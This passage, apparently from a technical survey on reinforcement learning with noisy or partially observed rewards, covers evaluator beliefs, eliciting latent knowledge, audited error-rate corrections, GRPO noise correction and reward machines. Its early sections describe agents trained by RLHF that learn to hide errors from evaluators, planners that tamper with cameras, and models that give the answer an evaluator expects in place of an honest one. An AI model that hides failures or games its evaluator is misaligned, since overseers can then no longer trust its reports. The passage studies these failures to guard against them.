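A more suspicious evaluator can prevent agents from hiding errors. An agent no longer benefits from hiding them once the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6, because the evaluator then rates a log that doesn't mention CUDA lower than an admitted failure. Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of simulated evaluators with different levels of suspicion, and the agents' behaviour changed at exactly the level the theory predicted.

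But an evaluator's suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver and receive a reward of 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that the resulting log conceals a failure rates it at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly averages −2.5 in both true reward and the evaluator's rating. RLHF therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail, because the attempt shows the evaluator that the agent is hiding nothing.

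No other level of suspicion would make the agent stop. Nine times in ten, trying CUDA with errors hidden produces the same log as stopping. The other time it produces a visible success, so its average rating is always higher than the rating for stopping.

A second example reverses the roles, so a success can be invisible. After installing the programming language Python, the agent can try to install NumPy, a Python package. The attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 5 and a failure is worth −1. With default settings, a success leaves the same log as skipping NumPy. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove its success, but the evaluator finds the long log annoying, which carries a penalty of 1.

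The default installation is best, with an average gain of 2. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a log with no mention of NumPy means success, they give the agent 4.5 for such a log, so the agent skips the work. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent turns on detailed logging and gains 1.5 instead of 2.

### Allowing for the evaluator's beliefs

The learning algorithm in these examples assumes that the evaluator sees everything. If the designer instead knows the evaluator's beliefs and builds them into the algorithm, enough comparisons determine the ratings B·G up to a constant. The designer then has to recover G from those ratings.

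We can treat G as a list of numbers, one for each trajectory, and B as a matrix that turns this list into ratings, one for each log. If a change G′ satisfies B·G′ = 0, then B·(G + G′) = B·G, so the evaluator would make the same choices whether their true return function were G or G + G′.

Some of these changes aren't possible, because G′, like any return, must be a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the changes that meet both conditions the *ambiguity*. They prove that the comparisons determine G up to a constant if and only if the ambiguity contains nothing but zero.

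**A case where the designer recovers the return.** An evaluator compares two actions worth −1 and 2. They see only a signal that correctly identifies the action two times out of three, and they initially consider both actions equally likely. After a signal for the first action, they expect 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0. After a signal for the second, they expect 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 2 = 1. If β = 1, they prefer the second signal 73% of the time, so the designer infers a difference of 1 between the ratings.

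The designer also knows that the evaluator's belief in the second action rises by only 1/3, from 1/3 to 2/3, when the signal changes. The designer therefore correctly infers that the true difference is 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3. The signal has a = b = 1/3, so J = 1/3, and the difference shrinks by the usual factor of J.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's comparisons therefore determine only an average of the rewards for these two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the true rewards of 10 and 10 produce the same choices as 0 for an open success and 20 for one with errors suppressed. If CUDA again succeeds half the time, the second pair of rewards gives an average return of −1.5 for trying CUDA openly and 8 for trying it with errors suppressed. A learner with a perfect model of the evaluator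 could infer this second pair and hide its errors.

The NumPy example also has two trajectories with the same log, but the designer can work out the return of each because returns are sums of rewards. Comparing the ratings of an empty log and a log that shows only a failed NumPy installation reveals how much a failure lowers the return. The designer adds this amount to the return for "Python installed, NumPy failed", whose log is also unambiguous, to get the return for installing Python and stopping. The designer can then use the rating of the ambiguous log to work out the return for a silent success.

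Lang and colleagues simulated two versions of each example. The usual algorithm chose the wrong policy in all four simulations. An algorithm that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs chose the right policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons had left some ambiguity. In the fourth, the CUDA example from the table, it still chose a policy that hid errors.

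Allowing for the evaluator's beliefs can make an algorithm's choices worse if several return functions still fit the evaluator's comparisons. Suppose two options look identical to the evaluator and are both worth 0, while a third looks different and is worth 1. The usual algorithm rates all three correctly and chooses the third. If the evaluator considers the first two equally likely, an algorithm that allows for this could assign them 10 and −10. These values fit the comparisons just as well, because they average 0, but they lead the algorithm to choose the first option. The algorithm would need a further rule, such as a cautious one, for choosing among the return functions that fit.

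### When the model of the evaluator is wrong

One objection is that nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Beliefs differ from person to person, and in a complicated environment people don't assign a probability to every possible trajectory.

The designer also can't estimate the evaluator's beliefs from the same comparisons. In the CUDA example, the evaluator gives −2 to a log that mentions only the driver. They might be 50% sure of a hidden failure and subtract 1 for concealment, or 30% sure and subtract 5. Both explanations give the same ratings for this log and every other log, because no log is unique to a hidden failure.

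Lang and colleagues reply with a robustness theorem. If the comparisons would determine the return under the correct beliefs, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. The constant of proportionality can be large when the observations give the evaluator little information. In the example with two actions, if the evaluator trusted the signal 67% and the designer assumed 70%, the designer would infer a difference of 2.5 instead of 3. If the evaluator trusted the signal only 55%, a designer who assumed 52% would infer 7.5, and one who assumed 49% would get the sign wrong.

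The theorem therefore doesn't help much against large mistakes about what people believe, and it doesn't apply where ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter for the reward, instead of their beliefs about the entire state. For example, a supervisor may have no opinion about the positions of individual valves but will have some idea of how many leaks are sealed.

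Lang and Forré (2025) develop the theory of such belief models further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They introduce "belief model covering", a weaker requirement than having an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. As a preliminary proposal for meeting it in practice, they suggest adapting a *foundation model* (a large model trained on broad data) and using its internal representations to mimic those beliefs. The designer then wouldn't have to write the beliefs down, but would still need some assurance that the representations match what the evaluator believes in cases where the evaluator is fooled.

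*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that people's beliefs about the learner's abilities also shape the preferences they give, and examines which beliefs would be best for them to hold. For example, a supervisor who sees the robot start a difficult repair might approve if they expect it to finish the job, and disapprove if they expect it to break the pipe. A learner that modelled only the supervisor's beliefs about what had already happened would misinterpret both judgements.

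### Asking the model what happened

The designer could try to remove the evaluator's need to guess, instead of modelling the guesses. The robot may have evidence that a leak is still open, so the company could train it to answer questions about its repairs. Lang and colleagues note that this would bring evaluators closer to seeing everything, if they could trust the answers.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. The model may well represent the tampering internally, since it has to predict what the cameras will show. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is how to train the model to report such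 facts.

An evaluator who asks a model questions in order to reward correct answers can reward only the answers they believe to be correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a formal account of how this can go wrong in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an *honest* answer as the one the model itself considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most probable.

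Suppose the company asks the robot about 1,000 repairs in training, and the robot always knows the truth:

| Repairs | Honest robot's score | Evaluation simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator judges all 1,000 correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluator misjudges 20, always those with a cap on the sensor | 980 | 1,000 |

In the second row, training favours the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this for *robustly capable* models, which collect as much reward as possible under any change in the environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that such a model can learn to predict, then the model is an evaluation simulator. Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect, because a simulator can't reproduce them.

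In the first row, training doesn't distinguish between the two robots. If a cap later fools the evaluator for the first time, the honest robot will answer that the leak is open, and the simulator will answer that it is sealed. Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect feedback in training doesn't remove this risk. The training method may still produce the simulator if it is indifferent between robustly capable models and the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside training.

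One example is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels all the training examples correctly. The model might learn to predict whether code is correct, or whether the engineer would say it is. The two predictions differ when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The same problem as with G and G_obs can arise even when evaluators see all the data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator raw measurements from a laser scanner. The operator has the same measurements but can't interpret them, so the drone may be able to determine much more about the shape and distance of nearby objects.

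The impossibility theorem shows that training can produce the simulator, but doesn't show that this is likely. Real training methods may favour either the simulator or the alternative, perhaps because one is easier to learn, and the theorem doesn't establish which. It covers methods that depend only on the model's behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that also examined the model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using such methods to provide feedback, but don't offer a solution.

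They also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If a robot represented pipes only by their pressures and flows, and had no variable for "sealed", the company would first have to work out what an honest answer to its question would be.

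## Measuring the error rates and correcting the reward

The company can avoid modelling a supervisor's beliefs by going back to the gas sensor and having an inspector audit it. Using the audit's estimates of a and b, the company can work out how many leaks the robot seals and give the robot a reward that is correct on average.

### Auditing the sensor

Suppose the inspector finds 200 leaks that the robot failed to seal, and the sensor had reported "sealed" for 20 of them. The estimate of a is 20/200 = 0.1, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.021, so the true value is probably between 0.06 and 0.14. If the sensor also missed 40 of 200 good repairs, the estimate of b is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.028. These estimates give J = 0.7, with a standard error of √(0.021² + 0.028²) = 0.035.

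If the company chooses which repairs to inspect based on their reports, it has to weight each group by its real size before estimating a. Suppose the robot seals one leak in ten, and the inspector checks 100 repairs with "sealed" reports and 100 with "not sealed" reports. On average, 53 of the first group and 98 of the second are failures. Dividing 53 by 151 gives a = 0.35, which is far too high because "sealed" reports make up half of the sample but only 17% of all reports. Out of 1,000 repairs, 170 get "sealed" reports and 830 don't, so the weighted numbers of failures are about 90 and 810, and a = 90/900 = 0.1.

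El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove how large an audit has to be. The estimate of J is within a fraction δ of the true value, with probability at least 1 − η, if the audit includes at least

2 / (δ²J²) × ln(4/η)

failures and the same number of successes. For J = 0.7, an error of at most 10% and a probability of 95%, this comes to about 1,790 of each. The standard errors above suggest that 200 of each would be enough. The bound is higher because it holds whatever the error rates are and doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation.

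### From the report's frequency to the event's

With audited error rates, as with anchor points, a share q of "sealed" reports means that the share of leaks the robot really seals is

p = (q − a) / J.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If 38% of the reports are "sealed", then p = (0.38 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.40. But if a is 0.15 on these pipes, perhaps because they have more joints than the pipes in the audit, then p = 0.23/0.65 = 0.354.

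Even if the audit covered the right pipes, its sampling error carries over to the estimate. With 1,000 reports and the audit above, the estimate of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.033. A million reports would reduce it only to 0.024, because the remaining error comes from the audit.

A small error in a shifts the estimate of p by (1 − p)/J times the error, and a small error in b shifts it by p/J times the error. If the robot seals 5% of its leaks, an error in a shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in b, so the inspector should spend most of the audit on failures.

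The formula can also give an impossible answer, such as p = −0.04 when only 7% of reports are "sealed". This might be chance in a small batch, but in a large one it means that the audited value of a is too high for these repairs.

### Estimating the error rates without an audit

A company without an inspector can sometimes use anchor points or three independent detectors instead. If it has to find the anchor points with a model, it uses the highest predicted rate of "sealed" reports as 1 − b. This rate is likely to be too high because it is the highest of many imprecise predictions, so the estimate of b is likely to be too low. For example, if the highest prediction is 97% for one pipe, the company will conclude that b = 0.03.

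*Dual T* (2020) reduces this error by replacing part of the prediction with counting. It treats the 97% as the chance that the model would predict "sealed" for a leak that is certainly sealed. It then counts how often the sensor reports "sealed" for each of the model's predictions. If the sensor reported "sealed" for 79% of the cases where the model predicts "sealed", and for 14% of the others, the new estimate of 1 − b is 0.97 × 0.79 + 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.77, which is much closer to the true value of 0.8.

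A more recent method avoids relying on any single case. As de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, describe it, the designer looks for a group of cases that are almost all positive, and counts the reports within that group. (A *transition matrix* is the table of error rates.) For the leak sensor, the steps would be:

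1. Split the repairs into two halves. Use the first half to train a classifier that scores how likely each repair is to get a "sealed" report.
2. In the second half, find the cut-off score above which the share of "sealed" reports is highest, without letting the group above it fall below a minimum size.
3. Take the share of "sealed" reports in this group as the estimate of 1 − b.
4. Repeat the procedure for "not sealed" reports to estimate 1 − a.

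The minimum size involves a trade-off. If 5% of the repairs in the group are really failures, the sensor will report "sealed" for 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 76.5% of them, and the estimate of b will be 0.235 instead of 0.2. A smaller group may contain fewer failures, but it gives a less precise estimate. The standard error is 0.013 with 1,000 repairs and 0.04 with 100.

For a yes-or-no event, the main theorem says that the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

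(2/J) × (unavoidable impurity + shortfall) + √(2 ln(2/δ) / m).

The unavoidable impurity is the smallest share of wrong cases that any rule could achieve in a group of the required size. The shortfall is how much worse the learned rule is than the best one, and m is the number of cases in the group. De Juan and colleagues say that these are the first guarantees of this kind for a finite number of examples. They are loose, since the last term alone is 0.086 when m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. But that term shrinks like 1/√m, so quadrupling m halves it. The error of a prediction for a single case can shrink far more slowly. With ten features and a report rate that varies only moderately smoothly, halving it can take 4,096 times as many examples.

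In experiments with handwritten digits and printed letters, the method's error kept falling as the number of examples grew, while the error of the anchor-point method levelled off. But the method needs a nearly pure group of examples from each class, and it can work poorly when one class is rare, such as good repairs early in training. It also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, so an audit is better if the company can afford one.

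### A reward with the right average

Once the company knows a and b, it can look for two payments, x for a "sealed" report and y for a "not sealed" report, that average 1 after a good repair and 0 after a failed one:

0.8x + 0.2y = 1

0.1x + 0.9y = 0.

The solution is x = 1.286 and y = −0.143. In general, the *corrected reward* is

(report − a) / J,

which reverses the formula for the expected report, a + J × E. The robot still gets 1.286 for some leaks that it failed to seal, but it loses 0.143 on the rest, and these cancel: 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

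Natarajan and colleagues derived this correction for mislabelled training examples in 2013, and Wang and colleagues extended it to rewards with more than two levels. If the sensor distinguished "sealed", "weeping" and "open", for example, the company would solve three equations for three payments. This works as long as the matrix of error rates has an inverse, which for a yes-or-no event means that J isn't zero.

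With the corrected reward, a repair that uses sealant and time worth 0.75 earns 0.25 on average, instead of losing 0.05 as it did with the raw report. Idling for 100 steps earns nothing on average, and rewards from sensors with different values of J are on the same scale. But the correction doesn't help with a plastic cap over the sensor, because an open leak under a cap earns 1.286, more than a real repair earns on average.

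### The price in variance

The correction widens the gap between the two possible rewards from 1 to 1/J, so it multiplies the variance of the reward by 1/J². For the leak sensor, this factor is 2.04, and if half the repairs work, the variance rises from 0.248 to 0.505. For a sensor with a = b = 0.45, J is 0.1, so the rewards are 5.5 and −4.5 and the variance is 100 times as high.

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with the corrected reward still converges to the best policy. Their upper bound on the number of samples it needs is larger than the bound for true rewards by a factor of the same order, 1/J².

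Most of this difficulty comes from the sensor's errors rather than from the correction. The raw report varies less than the corrected reward, but it also shows a proportionally smaller difference between good and failed repairs, so a company comparing two repair methods would need the same number of trials with either. The corrected reward's larger values mainly cause trouble for learning algorithms whose steps grow with the size of the reward.

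For such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the raw and corrected rewards. For the leak sensor, an equal mix gives rewards of 1.143 and −0.071. Its variance is 1.47 times that of the raw report, compared with 2.04 times for the corrected reward alone, but the average reward is now 0.9 for a good repair and 0.05 for a failed one, instead of 1 and 0.

### Learning the error rates during training

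Wang and colleagues also estimate the error rates during training. Their method collects repeated rewards for the same state and action, infers the true reward from them, and counts how often the observed rewards differ from it. This works only if the true reward for each state and action is always the same. If the same repair on the same pipe works half the time, the method can't distinguish real variation in the outcome from sensor errors.

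Wang and colleagues tested the approach on standard control tasks and Atari games. Their estimated corrections raised the average score of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, by 84.6% over five Atari games at an error rate of 10%, and by 80.8% at 30%. In some tasks, learners did better with corrected rewards than with true ones. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the extra noise led the learners to explore more.

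Their method treats every state separately, and the designer has to specify how many reward levels there are. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) remove both limitations in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*. They train a neural network, the *reward critic*, to predict the whole distribution of observed rewards from the state, the action and the next state. Similar situations tend to have similar rewards, so the network can combine evidence from many similar situations. The learner then receives a reward based on the most probable observation instead of the actual one.

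The network sorts rewards into intervals, and its training error shows how many it needs. The error rises as intervals are added, until they match those of the process that scrambles the rewards, and then levels off. The general version of the method trains several critics with different numbers of intervals to find this point. Chen and colleagues compared their methods with earlier ones in 48 combinations of task and error pattern. Their methods had the highest return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 combinations, compared with 11 for the best earlier method.

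The critic works without known error rates, but only if the correct reward is the most common observation. For a yes-or-no event, this means a and b must both be below one half. The state must also contain whatever determines the reward. Suppose the robot's repairs work 60% of the time and its cameras can't distinguish good repairs from failed ones. If the sensor then reports "sealed" 52% of the time, "sealed" is the most probable report, and the critic would give a full reward for every attempt.

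### Paying the probability instead

The company could also pay the probability that the leak is sealed, given the report. This may seem more natural than paying 1.286 for something worth at most 1. But the probability depends on how often the robot succeeds:

| Share of leaks sealed | Probability after "sealed" | Probability after "not sealed" | Average payment at the fixed 50% rates |
|---|---|---|---|
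| 5% | 0.296 | 0.012 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.182 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.986 | 0.667 | 0.70 |

Suppose the company calculates the probabilities when the robot seals half its leaks, and keeps using 0.889 and 0.182 as the rewards as training continues. The average reward is correct at first. If the robot then improves to sealing 90%, its average reward is only 0.70 per repair, and if it gets worse and seals 5%, the average is still 0.28. The corrected reward avoids this error because it depends only on the sensor's error rates.

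Recalculating the probabilities for each new policy would make the average correct again, but the difference in reward between good and failed repairs would still be too small. When the robot seals 5% of its leaks, the difference is only 0.7 × (0.296 − 0.012) = 0.20. If the cost of sealant is deducted from its reward, the robot would then have little reason to attempt a repair.

The probability is still the better choice for decisions about a single repair. A robot deciding whether to apply a second coat needs the probability that the first one worked, which is 89%. The corrected reward, 1.286, isn't a probability. The probability is also better for scoring past repairs made by a policy that is no longer changing. If half of those repairs worked, its mean squared error is 0.126, compared with 0.255 for the corrected reward.

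The probability can also serve as a reward in training if it accounts for what the robot did. Suppose the company knows how often each kind of repair works on each kind of pipe, and uses that as the starting belief instead of the robot's overall success rate. The average reward is then correct for every policy, because the starting beliefs change with the robot's behaviour. A smear of sealant that never seals anything would receive no reward, whatever the sensor reported. However, a company that knew this much about every action would have little need for the sensor.

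With some detectors, one verdict is much more trustworthy than the other. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures how likely an answer is to be wrong after each verdict. When a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, nearly all the answers it rejected were wrong, but it caught only 9–13% of the wrong answers. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 0.9, so J was at most about 0.13 and a corrected reward would have very high variance. The paper instead recommends treating rejected answers as reliable examples of mistakes and accepted answers as unlabelled. The public tests for programming problems were less one-sided, since they caught 82–91% of the wrong programs.

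### Backward and forward correction

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections for training language models. The *backward* correction turns each verdict into a corrected reward, so that the average update is the same as with a perfect verifier. The *forward* correction changes how much each answer contributes to the update, so that the average update points in the right direction but may have the wrong size. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate b.

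To see how this is possible, suppose an accepted answer gets the weight b and a rejected answer gets b − 1. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the average weights are:

- correct answer: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0
- wrong answer: 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7.

On average, training then leaves correct answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely. A different value of a would change the −0.7 but not the 0, so the designer doesn't need to know a. The weights also don't involve dividing by J, so they stay small even if the verifier is poor. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and the forward correction learned faster and remained stable at higher error rates.

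The designer can estimate b during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based checker rejects 620 of 1,000 answers, and the small model rechecks 62 of them and finds 8 that are correct. This suggests that about 80 of the 620 rejected answers are correct. If all 380 accepted answers are also correct, b = 80/460 ≈ 0.17. Assuming they are all correct is usually reasonable, because rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers. But if 60 of them were wrong, the true value would be 80/400 = 0.2.

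Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues rechecked about 10% of rejections. In a test where the checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

### Why group normalisation cancels the correction

When GRPO normalises the rewards within a group, it removes any correction made beforehand. In the earlier group, where two of eight answers passed, correcting the rewards to 1.286 and −0.143 changes the mean from 0.25 to 0.214 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.619, but the advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58.

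The corrections therefore have to come after this step, and Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues apply them there. El Mansouri and colleagues correct the rewards before the step but change the step itself. They subtract the group's mean as usual, then divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. They estimate the true variance by subtracting the part due to the verifier's errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. For a verifier with the leak sensor's error rates and a model that is right half the time, this gives 0.505 − 0.255 = 0.25, the true variance. The variance estimate can be negative in a small group, so they set a small positive minimum.

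They also consider Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Errors multiply its average update by J. In ordinary GRPO, the factor is J times the ratio of the true standard deviation to that of the reports. With the leak sensor's error rates, the ordinary GRPO update keeps 70% of its strength on questions that the model gets right half the time, but only 45% on questions that it gets right 5% of the time.

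Training for longer may not make up for a weaker update, because training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty doesn't pass through the verifier, so it counts for more when errors shrink the reward, just as the cost of sealant does. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training with such a penalty settles at a lower accuracy if the verifier makes errors. For Dr. GRPO, a designer could also restore the balance between reward and penalty by multiplying the penalty by J.

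They tested the correction on two small models, first with simulated errors and then with existing reward models. They measured the reward models' error rates on a set of answers that were half correct and half wrong. Most of the tests used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The results for Dr. GRPO include:

| Model and source of reward | a | b | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
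|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, simulated errors | 0.1 | 0.2 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, simulated errors | 0.1 | 0.2 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AceMath reward model | 0.02 | 0.392 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AceMath reward model | 0.02 | 0.392 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reward model for code | 0.53 | 0.233 | 9.0% | 10.5% |

With accurate rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B 65.7%, so the Llama model did better with corrected rewards than with accurate ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction prevents overfitting. The difference could also come from variation between runs.

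One of their comparisons hints at how large this variation could be. They trained a model with ordinary GRPO on uncorrected rewards, and again on corrected rewards divided by their standard deviation. By their argument, the two procedures should give identical advantages, but the accuracies were 76.5% and 72.8% with one reward model, and 72.4% and 73.1% with the other. Gains of two or three points are therefore weak evidence, although the correction helped in every Dr. GRPO test. Gupta and Joshi add that restoring clipping, a standard limit on the size of updates, raised the uncorrected results by about 6 points, so part of the damage may come from the training setup.

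### When one pair of error rates is not enough

All these corrections use average error rates, and they can fail if the errors depend on the content of the answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that forward correction didn't help when wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. A verifier with such a reference accepts the model's most frequent mistake every time, so the average error rate is a poor estimate of how often it accepts that mistake.

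Error rates can also change as the learner improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so *a*, the fraction of wrong answers accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Weaker models tended to make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, which made the answer look right.

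The false-negative rate also varied, mainly with problem difficulty. Judges often solved a problem themselves and compared answers, so when they got a hard problem wrong, they rejected correct answers to it. Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter.

A correction based on old error rates can fail badly after a change like this. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers throughout, and the designer measured a = 0.32 before training, so J = 0.58. If a rises to 0.83, a wrong answer earns an average of (0.83 − 0.32)/0.58 = 0.88, while a correct one still earns 1, so the reward only slightly favors correct answers. However, Zhou and colleagues compared different models, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how far a verifier's error rates move in this way as one model trains.

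Audits should use the learner's own recent work. El Mansouri and colleagues created their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs. If such mistakes are easier to spot than a model's real ones, this method underestimates a.

Repeated audits also have to be large enough to detect a change. If a rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the difference between two audits of 200 failures has a standard error of 0.033, so the company could easily miss the increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 680 failures in each audit. Rechecking only rejected answers, as Cai and colleagues do, would not reveal the change, because every false positive is among the accepted ones.

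## Rewarding a sequence of uncertain events

A corrected reward handles one event at a time, but many tasks earn a reward only when several events happen in order. Suppose the company wants the robot to seal a leak and then refit the pipe's insulation, and insulating an open leak is worth nothing. If the robot attempts each step once, and each has a sensor with a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and independent errors, the company can multiply the two corrected rewards:

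| Reports | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both positive | 1.286 × 1.286 = 1.65 |
| One positive | 1.286 × −0.143 = −0.18 |
| Neither positive | −0.143 × −0.143 = 0.02 |

The average is 1 if both events happened and 0 otherwise, but the variance grows with each additional event. For a job in which everything went well, the variance is 0.33 with one event, 0.76 with two and 3.1 with five.

This method also needs exactly one report per event. But a robot that can try each step many times, in any order, produces a long stream of reports that may be wrong, and the company needs a way to infer the job's progress from them.

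### Reward machines and the gold mine

A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that reads events in sequence and pays reward on its transitions. Li and colleagues explain the idea with their mining robot, which has to dig up at least one piece of gold and deliver it to a depot. The machine needs two states, apart from the end of the task:

- **No gold yet.** Digging up gold moves the machine to the next state. Visiting the depot does nothing.
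- **Has gold.** Reaching the depot pays 1 and ends the task.

The robot's position and the machine's state together determine the reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning works if the robot knows both. Position alone isn't enough to determine the reward, because the robot can arrive at the depot with or without gold.

After each step, a *labelling function* gives the machine a list of the events that really happened, such as "dug up gold" or "reached the depot". The robot doesn't have this function. Instead it has an *abstraction model*, a fallible source of information about the events or the machine's state, such as a sensor, a classifier or a large pretrained model.

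In the mine, four cells on the far side contain gold and two nearer ones contain iron pyrite. The robot's abstraction model gives one of the pyrite cells a 0.6 chance of containing gold and the other a 0.3 chance. The robot always recognises the depot.

### Three ways to track the machine's state

**Trusting each label.** The robot treats an event as real if its probability is at least 50%, and updates the machine's state accordingly. After digging in the 0.6 cell, it treats it as certain that it has gold. One wrong label puts the machine in the wrong state, and the robot works out every later state from that one.

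**Updating as if the labels were independent.** The robot keeps a belief over the machine's states. At each step it considers every state the machine might have been in and every set of events that might have happened, multiplies their probabilities, and adds up the results for each new state. In the mine this comes to

new chance of having gold = old chance + (1 − old chance) × chance that this dig produced gold.

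Li and colleagues call this *independent belief updating*.

**Predicting the state from the whole history.** A model, such as a recurrent neural network, computes a belief over the machine's states directly from everything the robot has observed and done so far. Li and colleagues call this *temporal dependency modelling*. The model can learn that two labels are linked, but it needs training data that includes the machine's true state.

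### Digging twice in the same cell

Independent updating looks like an improvement on trusting each label, because it keeps track of uncertainty. But suppose the robot digs repeatedly in the 0.3 cell:

| Digs in the same cell | Computed chance of having gold | Justified chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.657 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.972 | 0.3 |

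The computed figures would be right for digs in different cells, each with an independent 0.3 chance of gold. In a single cell, either every dig produces gold or none does, so the second dig adds nothing. Treating two sensors that share their errors as independent is a similar mistake, but here a single detector repeats its own error over time.

In a small grid, the designer can fix this by updating the belief only the first time the robot digs in each cell. Li and colleagues point out that this fix doesn't work in a world with infinitely many states, where the robot never returns to exactly the same situation but similar situations produce similar errors.

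Independent updating also can't lower a belief. Suppose the robot digs up a lump that is equally likely to be gold or pyrite, then sees in better light that it is pyrite. The probability that the robot has gold should fall from 0.5 to 0. But the machine has no transition from "has gold" back to "no gold yet", so the formula can't lower the 0.5, whatever the later label is.

*RM-VLM* (2026) takes its labels from a vision-language model. Each update also uses the event's true-positive and false-positive rates, and a prior about which events can occur together in a given state. This makes better use of a single label, but it doesn't show whether the next label will repeat the same error.

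### What the best policy depends on

Li and colleagues prove three theorems about such tasks.

The first is that the task is equivalent to a partially observable process whose hidden state combines the state of the world with the state of the machine. Any method for such processes could therefore solve it in principle, including one that ignores the machine and remembers everything.

The second is that the choice of abstraction model makes no difference to the best possible behaviour. The model calculates its output from the robot's history, so a robot with the same history and unlimited ability to learn could do the calculation itself. A good abstraction model only makes the best policy easier to find.

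The third concerns a robot that also sees the true labels. If the robot observes the full state of the world, the labels don't change the best behaviour, because the state and action already determine them. They can matter if part of the state is hidden. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 at every press for the whole episode, the other gives nothing, and the robot's observations don't show which is which. Without labels, the robot can only guess, and it averages 0.5 per press. If a label revealed the rewarding button after the first press, the robot could get 1 on every later press.

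They also ask whether each tracking method is *consistent*, meaning that some ideal abstraction model would make its belief correct after every possible history:

| Method | World fully observed | World partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting each label | consistent | not always |
| Independent updating | consistent | not always |
| Predicting from the whole history | consistent | consistent |

Consistency is a weak guarantee. All three methods are consistent in the mine because it is fully observed, but the first two still go wrong there because the robot's model isn't the ideal one. The third method is consistent almost by definition, since its ideal model outputs the correct belief. The difficulty is training such a model.

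### Reversing through a red light

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the mine and in three larger environments. In Traffic Light, a car fetches a package and drives home past a traffic light. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves a house. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car touches the pillar whose colour matches an instruction.

For the larger environments, they trained the abstraction models on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour each, labelled with the true events and machine states. They ran every method eight times and compared it with an "oracle" that saw the true labels and with a recurrent network that had memory but no reward machine.

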